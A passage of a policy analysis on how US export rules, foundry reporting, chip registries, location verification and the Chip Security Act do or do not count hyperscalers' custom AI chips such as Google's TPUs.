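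Lawyers doubt parts of this. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable". WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal power to regulate the provision of computing capacity at all, because BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have granted that power but has not become law. If a court agreed, the part of the rule that covers rentals would be the most vulnerable. The controls on physical shipments have an older and stronger legal basis.

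### What the monthly reports contain

The exclusion for American companies in the five new licence countries comes closest to a running record of hyperscalers' own chips. The National Law Review lists what each report must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the export-control category, down to the paragraph
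- the product's name and stock-keeping number
- the TPP, quantity and date

The report is due by the first business day of the following month. Katten writes in its opening summary that the American recipients must report, but in its detailed account it places the duty on the exporter, as Morrison Foerster does. A hyperscaler that ships its own hardware to itself is both exporter and recipient, so it must report under either reading.

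The structure of the rule suggests that the reports cover such shipments. The licence requirement applies to any chip within 3A090 or 4A090, apart from memory, and the exclusion applies to any qualifying recipient with an American parent. A shipment within one company is still an export. The terms that the law firms describe do not exempt it from reporting, and a hyperscaler that did not report would lose the exclusion and need a licence.

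If Google sent 5,000 Ironwoods to its Singapore site in December 2026, then by the first business day of January BIS should have the names of the Google companies involved, the product, its TPP of 36,912 and the quantity. That is better information than any outside analyst has about a shipment of TPUs. BIS would have the TPP even if Google had never published the chip's specifications, because the exporter has to state it.

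BIS could add up the reports over time, but the total would not be a full inventory, since it would leave out chips that arrived before 19 November 2026. No report is required when chips later break or go into storage. Google also would not have to report moving a rack between two of its own buildings in Singapore, because neither the user nor the use would change. The required fields include no serial numbers, so BIS could not use the reports to check whether a particular chip in a rack was one that Google had declared.

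The larger limit is geographical, because the duty covers only five countries and leaves out the United States and most of its allies. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, which roughly indicates how much the duty excludes, although the share for custom chips alone could be higher or lower. The reports go to BIS, so public analysts gain nothing directly.

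### A bill on chip exports

Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it the following month. The bill would let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips to China and other countries of concern, much as it can with large arms sales.

For custom chips, the bill's technical definitions matter less than its trigger for congressional review, which is a proposed export to one of those countries. Congress could review Amazon's plan to send a Trainium3 to China if the chip met the bill's performance limits, but it would not review one that Amazon installed in Indiana, however those limits were drawn. The bill would make some exports harder, but it would not produce a count of chips in the United States.

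### Does a chip at home need counting?

A defender of the present system can reply that it should work this way, because export controls exist to keep advanced chips and their computing power from China and other restricted countries. If Google keeps a TPU in its own building in Iowa, the chip has not been diverted, and counting it would add paperwork without stopping a smuggler. BIS's account of the November rule fits this view. The agency chose the five new licence countries because of their diversion risk, and says the rule ensures that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements".

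The reply is strong on hardware. Smugglers generally need someone to sell them a chip, and a hyperscaler has little reason to sell hardware it bought to run its own services. A TPU would also be harder to resell than an Nvidia server, because it depends on Google's software and works best when linked to many others. The fact that BIS has no count of TPUs in Iowa is therefore poor evidence that its controls on smuggling are failing. Google's sales to outside customers weaken this argument somewhat, because those customers have less control over where the chips end up, but any later export would still fall under the EAR.

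It is weaker on computing power. The November rule applies only to data centres abroad, and the National Law Review notes that it does not cover capacity rented from a US facility. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 Ironwoods in Iowa, with 369 million TPP or about 31 times the threshold, without a licence under this rule. Sanctions or rules on military use might still forbid a particular customer. But if the aim is to stop Chinese developers from training advanced models on American chips, it is hard to see why the same rental should need a licence in Finland but not in Iowa. To close this gap, BIS would need to know who was renting the chips in Iowa as well as how many there were.

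The reply also overlooks reasons to count chips other than detecting diversion. A government might want to know which companies can train the largest models, or to prove to another government that it is keeping to an agreed limit on training. Both tasks require information about chips that went where they were supposed to go. It is reasonable that BIS doesn't collect this information, since its rules were written for another purpose, but export records therefore omit the companies' chips in the United States.

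Export policy has sometimes depended on a count of chips inside the United States. Under the diffusion rule, a company could apply for an authorization to equip data centres around the world without a separate licence for each shipment. The conditions remain in CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the regulations. An American company with this authorization could place no more than half of its total AI computing power outside the United States, no more than a quarter outside the United States and a list of close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country not on that list. The total was the combined TPP of all the chips at the 3A090.a level that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

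Applying those percentages required counting a company's chips at home, including custom ones. With an estimated 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, Google could have had up to 350,000 H100e in a single country not on the list. Counting only its roughly 1 million H100e of Nvidia hardware would have reduced that limit to 70,000. The conditions required measurement on fixed reporting dates, so a company using the authorization would have had to keep its total up to date. BIS abolished the authorization in November 2026, in the same rule that introduced the monthly reports.

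## What the foundry knows and must report

TSMC makes the current AI chips of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, as well as Nvidia's. Its production records therefore cover both custom and merchant chips, including chips that are never sold to outside customers. Since 2025, US rules have required foundries to report some of this production to BIS. However, foundries report only on chip designers that BIS has not yet vetted, and all four hyperscalers were on the vetted list from the start.

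### A small number of suppliers

Few companies can make logic dies for a modern accelerator, and only three, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. More companies do packaging. Liu (2026), in *IC design firms race to secure packaging capacity*, described packaging and testing as the supply chain's most pressing bottleneck and said designers were looking for more partners. Each added partner would hold part of the record.

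Since every accelerator with this type of memory needs all three inputs, the suppliers' records can be checked against one another. A hypothetical chip might have one die of 800 square millimetres and eight stacks of memory. About 64 of these dies fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, and if 70 per cent work, each wafer yields 45 chips. A million chips therefore need about 22,000 wafers and 8 million memory stacks. If the foundry's records showed 22,000 wafers but the memory makers had delivered 12 million stacks, 4 million stacks would be unaccounted for. They might be in a warehouse, or in half a million chips whose dies came from another foundry. The check works only if the memory makers know which chip their stacks are for, because the same type of stack can go into a TPU or an Nvidia chip.

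The foundry knows most about the silicon itself and least about what happens to it after delivery.

| Fact | What the foundry knows |
|---|---|
| Customer | The company that placed the order, which may be a design partner |
| Quantity | Wafers shipped, and working dies if it tests them |
| Manufacturing process | Exactly |
| Transistor count | For each die, but for the whole package only if it does the packaging or asks the packager |
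| Performance | Mostly what the designer states |
| Place | The first delivery address |
| Final site, owner and user | Only what the customer chooses to tell it |

In the introduction to its foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave two reasons why a foundry doesn't know how fast a chip is. Contracts can forbid the foundry to analyse confidential information such as a customer's design file, and it is hard to work out a chip's performance from the file anyway.

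The uncertainty about final users has already caused one serious failure. In 2024 a die in a Huawei AI processor turned out to match one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, another Chinese company. TSMC knew who had ordered the die and how many it had made, but could not tell from that where the dies would end up.

### The presumption of January 2025

Before 2025, BIS treated more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign, and the foundry was supposed to investigate whether such a chip needed a licence. BIS came to think designers could get around this too easily. Some chips with fewer transistors are powerful enough for category 3A090, probably including Meta's 2024 MTIA. Its die would hold about 42 billion transistors at 100 million per square millimetre, roughly the density of Nvidia's H100. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and pay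 a separate packager to build it into something more powerful.

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packager exports, reexports or transfers an advanced logic chip, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. "Advanced" means that the foundry used a 16/14-nanometre process or a newer one, or built the chip with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors. The definition also covers many smartphone processors. BIS chose this definition because a foundry always knows which process it used but may have only the customer's word on the chip's performance.

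The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized", which makes its own statement of the chip's performance credible enough.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packager on a second BIS list does the packaging and gives the same attestation. The list began with about two dozen companies, including ASE, Amkor and TSMC itself.

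For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 200-square-millimetre die has 20 billion and passes, but a package with two of them has 40 billion and fails, so splitting a chip into several dies doesn't avoid the limit.

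Overcoming the presumption doesn't exempt a chip that exceeds the 3A090.a limits. Google's Ironwood TPU is far above them, so the usual controls apply if someone exports it. For a company like Google, approved status mainly lets TSMC accept the company's performance figures and ship its chips without first seeking a licence to work for it.

### Approved and authorized designers

An approved designer has passed a review by a committee of several US government agencies, which looks at the company's ownership, its record on export controls, its history of buying advanced chips, and its ability to prevent diversion. BIS lists the approved designers in supplement no. 6 to part 740 of its regulations. The first list named 33 companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, Nvidia and AMD.

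A designer qualifies as authorized without this review if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of US allies, and neither it nor its ultimate parent is based in Macau or a Group D:5 country. In return, it must give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

The foundry sends that information every quarter. Each report contains the designer's name, address and contact person, a completed vetting questionnaire, and a description of the 3A090.a chips sold, with product names, quantities and, where known, model numbers. The questionnaire covers signs of a front company, such as a freight forwarder listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying. The first reports covered 31 January to 30 April 2025 and were due a month later.

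The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant authorized status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a company would have kept it only if it had applied to become an approved designer, and only for 180 days after applying. Six days before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, so a company that applies on the last day can remain authorized until 29 June 2027. BIS extended the deadline because companies needed more time to apply and it needed more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers.

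Once BIS approves a designer, the foundry can stop reporting on it. The quarterly reports should therefore shrink as BIS works through the applications, and from mid-2027 they may cover only a few recent applicants.

### Which chips the reports leave out

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon accounted for 97 per cent of the computing power shipped by the five largest chip designers in Epoch AI's data in the last quarter of 2025. All four were on the first approved list. The rest came from Huawei, which cannot be approved or authorized because it is Chinese. The quarterly reports therefore cover almost none of the computing power in the best public estimates. Microsoft and Meta appear in neither the estimates nor the reports.

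The quarterly reporting duty very likely covers only authorized designers, although one sentence in the rule's introduction describes foundries as checking "authorized and approved IC designers" and reporting the results to BIS. The section that creates the duty applies it only to authorized designers, and BIS explains that the purpose is to learn about companies missing from the first approved list. BIS also reserves the power to require reporting on approved designers if they raise security concerns, which would be unnecessary if foundries already had to report on them.

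The omission makes sense for stopping smuggling, since Google is much less likely than an unknown start-up to be a front for Huawei. But it makes the reports a poor way to count computing power, because BIS receives the most detail about the companies with the fewest chips. The reports leave out Nvidia's chips for the same reason as Google's, so they don't cover custom chips any worse than Nvidia's, though Nvidia's published revenue partly makes up for the missing data.

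Removing the exemption for approved designers might not bring every TPU into the reports. Foundries report the quantity "sold" in a quarter, but the rule also describes the reports as covering exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If TSMC sends dies to another Taiwanese company for packaging, that may count as an in-country transfer. If it packages the chips itself and ships them straight to Iowa, it is unclear whether any of the three has occurred. A chip made, packaged and installed in the United States is even less likely to be covered, because an in-country transfer can take place only in a foreign country.

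### Google, Broadcom or both

The rule treats each chip as having a designer, but Google and Broadcom both do part of the design work on Ironwood. BIS added five definitions to its regulations for this rule, including one for "front-end fabricator" (its term for a foundry), but none for "IC designer".

There is a good case for treating Google as the designer. BIS won't approve a company that has never designed, packaged or tested a chip and has no credible plans to do so, on the grounds that such a company can't vouch for the performance of chips it didn't work on. By that logic, the designer is the company that can state a chip's performance, and Google decides which arithmetic units a TPU contains. But performance density also depends on die area, which comes from Broadcom's physical layout. Broadcom also orders the wafers, so a TSMC employee checking a new order would most naturally check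 Broadcom, as the customer.

For the TPU the answer makes no difference to the reports, because both companies are approved. It could make a difference for other chips.

| Chip | Hyperscaler | Design partners | Partners on the January 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google | Broadcom, MediaTek | Both |
| MTIA | Meta | Broadcom | Broadcom |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | Marvell, Alchip | Marvell only |
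| Trainium3 | Amazon | Alchip | None |
| Second-generation Maia | Microsoft | GUC, Marvell | Marvell only |

Alchip and GUC are Taiwanese, so each could qualify as an authorized designer. If TSMC treated Alchip as the designer of Trainium3, it would have to tell BIS every quarter how many of the chips it had sold, but it would report nothing if it treated Amazon as the designer. The reports would be valuable to BIS because public estimates of Trainium3 production are too uncertain for Epoch AI to use. TSMC would not have to report in either case if Alchip were among the companies that BIS has approved since January 2025.

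Corporate structure causes a similar problem. The list names Amazon.com, Inc., but Amazon's chip designers work at its subsidiary Annapurna Labs. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), a US trade body, asked BIS to treat the wholly owned subsidiaries of approved US companies as approved, wherever they are. It pointed out that the rule left the status of subsidiaries unsettled for packaging companies.

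If BIS ever required foundries to report on approved designers, it would have to decide whether TPUs should be listed under Google or Broadcom. If they were listed under Broadcom, they would appear alongside Meta's MTIA and OpenAI's new chip. BIS could probably tell them apart if the foundry used product names that outsiders would recognise.

### The changes of November 2026

The remote-access rule of November 2026 also revised the foundry rule to remove a legal weakness. The presumption mattered because a 3A090.a chip needed a licence for every destination, but that worldwide requirement came from the AI diffusion rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. A foundry could reasonably have wondered whether the presumption still had any force outside the countries that BIS already restricted. BIS has now given the presumption a separate basis by requiring a foundry or packager to get a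 licence to ship a 3A090.a chip anywhere if the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

The revision also limits the use of transistor counts. According to National Law Review, the second and third ways of overcoming the presumption no longer work for designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five countries with new licence requirements. These designers must be approved or authorized even if their chips are small. The limit also affects some friendly countries. Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized, so according to Holland & Knight they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

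TSMC responded within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company will halt some Chinese orders on 16-nanometre and newer processes unless the customer gets a US licence. Chinese designers will mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it knew of the rules and would comply where they applied.

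Drawing on reporting by Nikkei Asia, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* reports that TSMC is also holding some shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checks their compliance. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC has not confirmed this. Tom's Hardware also presents the presumption about 16- and 14-nanometre chips as new, although it dates from January 2025. In South Korea, ETNews's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) reports concern that the narrower packaging route will hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers.

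None of this changes what BIS learns about TPUs, Trainium, Maia or MTIA from the quarterly reports. Foundries must check more closely who owns their customers, but the new checks apply to designers outside the approved list.

### Burden and confidentiality

Most of the industry's detailed objections concern chips that have little to do with AI. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, a third of the basic limit. It also wanted an exemption for "multi-project wafers", on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. A run of these wafers typically produces a few hundred dies of each design, far too few for a serious AI system, but requires the same compliance work as a large order. Foundries had a similar complaint about the test chips they make to check their own processes.

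The association also objected that one step in the procedure seemed impossible. If a designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs the packager's attestation before it can ship the dies to that packager. So the packager must vouch for the finished product before it receives the dies, with only the planned design to go by. The association also asked whether "dummy" transistors count. These do no computing, and designers add them to keep the surface of a die even during manufacturing.

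BIS argued that it had kept the burden small by placing the reporting duty on a few foundries instead of a much larger number of designers and packagers. It expected the rule to produce about 375 additional licence applications a year. Its argument about the number of companies is good, but it doesn't answer the complaint about prototypes, because those foundries may still have to process thousands of harmless designs.

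These objections would be much weaker against a report limited to the largest AI chips. TSMC already has to count the Ironwood wafers it makes so that it can bill Broadcom for them, and the four hyperscalers' chips would add only a few lines to each quarterly report.

Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. BIS dealt with the secrecy of design files by using measures that don't require a foundry to open the files. But a production count is itself commercially sensitive, because it would show how much computing capacity Google planned to add, months before its rivals could otherwise see it. BIS already receives confidential quantities in licence applications, so a count for its own use would not be a new kind of disclosure. Publishing the count, or sharing it with a foreign inspector, would be much harder to justify to the companies.

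### If foundries reported everything

If BIS required foundries to report every 3A090.a chip, including those of approved designers and those shipped directly to the United States, it would have a far better count than any outside analyst. Product names in the reports would reveal the undisclosed mix of TPU generations. The count would have prevented the Trainium2 overestimate, and it would still work if Google dropped Broadcom and ordered directly from TSMC.

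BIS would need to specify whether foundries should count dies or packages, because one Blackwell package contains two dies and one TPU 8i Max will contain two 8i chips.

Losses after manufacturing are harder to account for. Some dies that work when they leave the foundry fail during packaging or final testing. If TSMC reported a million dies for a single-die chip and Google declared 950,000 chips, the missing 5 per cent might be scrap or might be in an undeclared data centre. To tell the two apart, an inspector would need the packager's records of failed parts, and perhaps the parts themselves.

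Such a count would still leave out chips from any foundry that did not report, including the Chinese foundries that make chips for Huawei. It would also include chips that are not yet running.

A foreign inspector would have more reason to trust a foundry's records than a hyperscaler's own inventory, because the hyperscaler wants to show it has few chips. But the inspector would need TSMC's cooperation, and TSMC depends on the hyperscalers for much of its business.

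The foundry's record also doesn't show who holds the chips after they leave the factory. In mid-2026 Broadcom was delivering Ironwoods to both Google and Anthropic. TSMC could have told BIS exactly how many it had made for Broadcom, but BIS would still have had to ask Broadcom how many went to each company. Proposals to register chips at the factory start from the same production count, but someone would have to update each entry after the chip leaves.

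## Chip registries and location tracking

A foundry can count the TPUs it makes, but it can't see where they go after the first delivery. A chip registry would track each chip, or each owner's holdings, from then on. A registry based on manufacture or possession would include a TPU that Google never sells, while one triggered by sales or exports could miss it. As of December 2026, the US tracking measure closest to becoming law starts with exports.

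### Four ways to enter one TPU

Suppose TSMC makes and packages an Ironwood TPU in Taiwan. Broadcom sells the finished module to Google, which installs it in Iowa and keeps it until it wears out.

| Event that creates an entry | Is this TPU entered? | When | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Yes | After packaging and final testing | TSMC |
| Sale | Only if a supplier's sale to Google counts | On delivery to Google | Broadcom |
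| Export | Not in a US registry, unless Google later sends it abroad | On shipment | The exporter |
| Possession | Yes | On delivery, or at the next inventory | Google |

The best time to enter a chip in a manufacture-based registry is after final testing, when the factory has discarded the failures, so that each entry stands for one working chip. The entry would at first name Broadcom, which ordered the chip, and someone would have to update it when Google took delivery and again when the chip reached Iowa.

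A sales registry modelled on Nvidia's business would record a designer's sales to outside customers, so this TPU would never appear in it. A registry of all changes of ownership would record Broadcom's sale to Google, but that sale depends on how Google organises its supply. If Google bought wafers from TSMC and hired another company to package them, nobody would sell a finished TPU.

A U.S. export registry would omit a chip shipped from Taiwan to Iowa, because the United States would count it as an import. Taiwan could record the same shipment as an export. If a U.S. factory made and packaged the chip, neither government would record an export, because the chip would not cross a border.

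A possession registry works for any custom chip, including old ones that no factory registered. Its weakness is that it relies on reports from the companies that have the most reason to hide their chips. The law would also have to specify who must register a chip when its owner, its user and the operator of the building are different companies.

A registry works best when it records both manufacture and possession. The factory reports each chip it makes, and the owner must then account for it. The registry also needs a rule for removing chips. If a company reported 20,000 Ironwoods as scrapped and half of them still worked, it would have 10,000 hidden chips, or about 23,000 H100e. Inspectors would need evidence that the company had destroyed all 20,000.

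### What the proposals would register

Most current proposals draw on two lines of work from 2023. Yonadav Shavit wanted to make limits on large training runs verifiable, and a registry for that purpose has to start at the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites his paper for the idea of tracking every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald turned to registries to address chip smuggling into China, which a registry can do starting at the border.

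*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out a procedure for locating AI chips under a treaty. Inspectors first establish where the chips are, either by checking companies' reports on site or by monitoring the factories. They then keep the chips under observation, using security cameras or an on-chip mechanism that reports location. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because many small sites may be able to train one model together.

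*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Global Compute Supply Registry as part of a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping training runs above an agreed size. The registry would track chips and other critical components from production to the organisations able to use them for the most advanced models. The paper also proposes a chain of custody, which would record each handover, and identity checks on buyers.

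This plan's factory tracking would cover TPUs automatically, but its identity checks apply to "compute buyers" and its location checks happen "post-sale". Google designs the TPU and buys the chips from Broadcom, so the rules would have to count that purchase as the sale. Otherwise the location checks would never begin.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production. They list only the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues as lacking a location registry, and credit it with production tracking instead. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so this is probably a fair reading of what the plan's supply registry is for.

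In principle, registries of this kind cover custom chips as well as Nvidia's. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, apply their analysis to AI accelerators of any type. The technical checks that would support a registry depend more on the particular chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and rates how ready each one is. One would count the operations a chip performs, and much of the evidence that this could work concerns Nvidia's H100, which already has internal counters for operations, memory use and power.

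Another design would scatter 10,000 small security circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, across a chip. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. A TPU probably has room for these circuits too, but Google would have to agree to add them.

Ansari found that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are also the least mature. A mechanism for counting operations on the chip could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A registry could start much sooner because serial numbers and visiting inspectors need no new chip technology. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access.

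### Locating a chip by signal delay

A remote location check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. The verifier sets up "landmark" servers at known places and checks a chip in three steps:

1. A server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the timer and uses the matching public key, held in the registry, to confirm which chip replied.

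The time gives an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server after a round trip of 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in air, 300 kilometres per millisecond, because radio links are faster than fibre. This raises the limit to 600 kilometres. Repeating the check from several servers narrows the area where the chip could be.

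An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shanghai and back takes at least 25 milliseconds at the speed of light. If the rules require a reply within 4 milliseconds, a chip smuggled to Shanghai fails the check.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research group. A signal in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond. Each extra millisecond spent in the chip or on an indirect cable route adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance, so the chip's firmware (its built-in software) has to respond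 quickly. An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to show that a chip is not in China, but it may not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres across the strait, and it cannot identify a building.

The cost of location tracking looks small. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that a company like Nvidia would need 100 to 500 landmark servers, costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and a firmware update costing under $1 million. Google spent about a thousand times the higher annual figure on TPUs in 2025.

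CSIS nevertheless warns that operators could fool the system with proxies or artificial delays, that some data centres have no outside connection, and that hyperscalers rarely run all their chips at once. The point about delays is weak, since a delay produces a failed check rather than a false pass. Idle chips are a bigger problem for counting. If 5 per cent of a million TPUs were switched off on a given day, 50,000 would not reply, and the verifier would have to find out whether they were in storage or had gone missing.

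If someone extracts the chip's private key, a proxy machine close to the server could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security weakness of the method.

To take part, a TPU would need a protected identity key whose public half is in the registry, firmware that signs replies, and a network connection to the landmark servers. Google would have to supply or permit all of these. For chips without a suitable key, Scher and Thiergart suggest placing a second processor beside the chip. This would locate only the second processor, so inspectors would also need a seal or enclosure that shows whether anyone has separated it from the TPU.

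### When one company designs, owns and operates the chip

When a foreign cloud company runs Nvidia chips, Nvidia can check on it because Nvidia designed the chips and their firmware. The cloud company controls the building, and its interests differ enough from Nvidia's for the check to have some value. If Google did the same for TPUs in its own data centres, it would be checking itself.

A successful reply proves that a machine holding the right key is near the server. If Google had created the keys, it could have kept copies and used them to answer from other machines. More simply, it could leave 50,000 TPUs out of the registry. Signal delay can show that a registered chip has moved, but the landmark servers would never contact the unregistered chips, so every check would succeed even though the total was wrong.

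TSMC or an outside inspector could prevent much of this by recording each chip's public key during final testing. The chip would generate the matching private key itself. The number of recorded keys should then match the number of working chips in the factory's records. Google would still write the firmware, so the inspector would also need to review the code that responds to the servers and watch for changes to it.

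Self-checking is more useful against smuggling than for verifying a treaty. An export regulator mainly wants to know whether Google has lost any chips, and Google has its own reasons to find out, since a contractor who steals a rack of TPUs is taking expensive hardware. A treaty inspector needs to know whether Google has declared all its chips, and Google or its government might benefit from an incomplete answer.

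CSIS fears that foreign customers will distrust American chips with tracking features and buy from other countries. That matters for Nvidia and for the TPUs that Google sells abroad, but hardly for the TPUs that Google keeps, because there is no buyer to lose. CSIS also warns that a chip that reports to an outside server gives hackers a new way in. That risk applies both to chips that are sold and to those that Google keeps.

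### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips abroad. By 4 December 2026 it was close to becoming law but had not passed. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea (2026) reported. In November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

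On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the bill in the final defence package, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported. Congress, which has passed a defence package every year for half a century, still had to pass this one. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, but Eastland's sources said the bill had changed very little, so earlier versions are a reasonable guide to what it will require.

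Bill Huizenga, one of the bill's sponsors, offered a full version to the House in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). His text covers products in export categories 3A090 and 4A090, and some related ones, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. Ironwood, Trainium2, Maia 200 and Meta's 2024 MTIA all meet that description. It excludes ordinary processors unless they are "graphics processing units or similar products". A TPU's purpose and export category suggest that it is covered, though a lawyer could dispute whether it is similar to a graphics processor.

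The duty applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers as existing export law defines them, so it covers a chip that Google sends to its own data centre in Finland, even though nobody has bought it. The bill does not extend its requirements to chips in the United States, such as a TPU in Iowa. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said before a Senate hearing with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Eastland.

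Commerce could accept several kinds of "chip security mechanism" for the TPU in Finland, including on-site audits, location checks based on signal delay, and a periodic statement by a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for. To use the last option, the company must satisfy Commerce that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The original bill had centred on location verification within 180 days.

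A hyperscaler could therefore meet the requirement abroad by vouching for its own hardware. If Google sold the same TPUs to a Finnish cloud company, it would no longer control them, and the buyer would probably need audits or location checks. Sold TPUs would then face closer tracking than those Google kept, which makes sense if the aim is to catch smugglers.

The June text also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to a chip. If a TPU had no usable key, Google could rely on audits or its own statement instead.

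One clause could lead to a real registry. It allows Commerce to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or exporting the chips. But Commerce does not have to keep the record, and it can demand information only about chips going to foreign countries.

Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. It would help with chips abroad, but verifying a treaty on AI training would also require information on the chips in American data centres, which even a compulsory record would leave out. Rehman also objects to the bill's call for "periodic" inspections, arguing that only random or short-notice visits would stop an operator from moving things before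 the inspectors arrive.

The June version is weaker than the March one in at least one respect. The March text that Rehman quotes required Commerce to make companies report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still outside a prohibited country. Under Huizenga's June text, Commerce "may" require such reports but does not have to.

If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, exported chips would need a tracking mechanism by about the end of 2027. Commerce would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and two more years to require them, so the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until late 2030.

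Industry has disputed whether location tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, another sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Even if he is right, his account covers only Nvidia's chips, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would each have to make tracking work on their own designs.

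### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Without waiting for the bill, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software is meant to help them show BIS inspectors which chips they have and where the chips are.

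An open-source program on each server collects data about the hardware and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On the two newer generations, cryptographic checks can also confirm that the chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system also uses communication delays to assess whether a chip is at an authorised location.

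Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if all of them were Hopper or Blackwell chips, they would be about 1.4 per cent of the 7 million that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but it has not disclosed a start date or any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

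The requirement has almost no effect on custom chips. It comes from Nvidia and covers only Nvidia's products, and the customers it applies to are neither American nor hyperscalers. If a foreign neocloud installed TPUs next to its Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia's tool would not track the TPUs, although the remote-access rule counts both towards the same threshold.

Google could impose a similar condition on the foreign companies that buy its TPUs, and its control of the software TPUs depend on would give it considerable leverage. The condition would bring those TPUs up to the standard Nvidia has announced, but it wouldn't cover the ones Google keeps.

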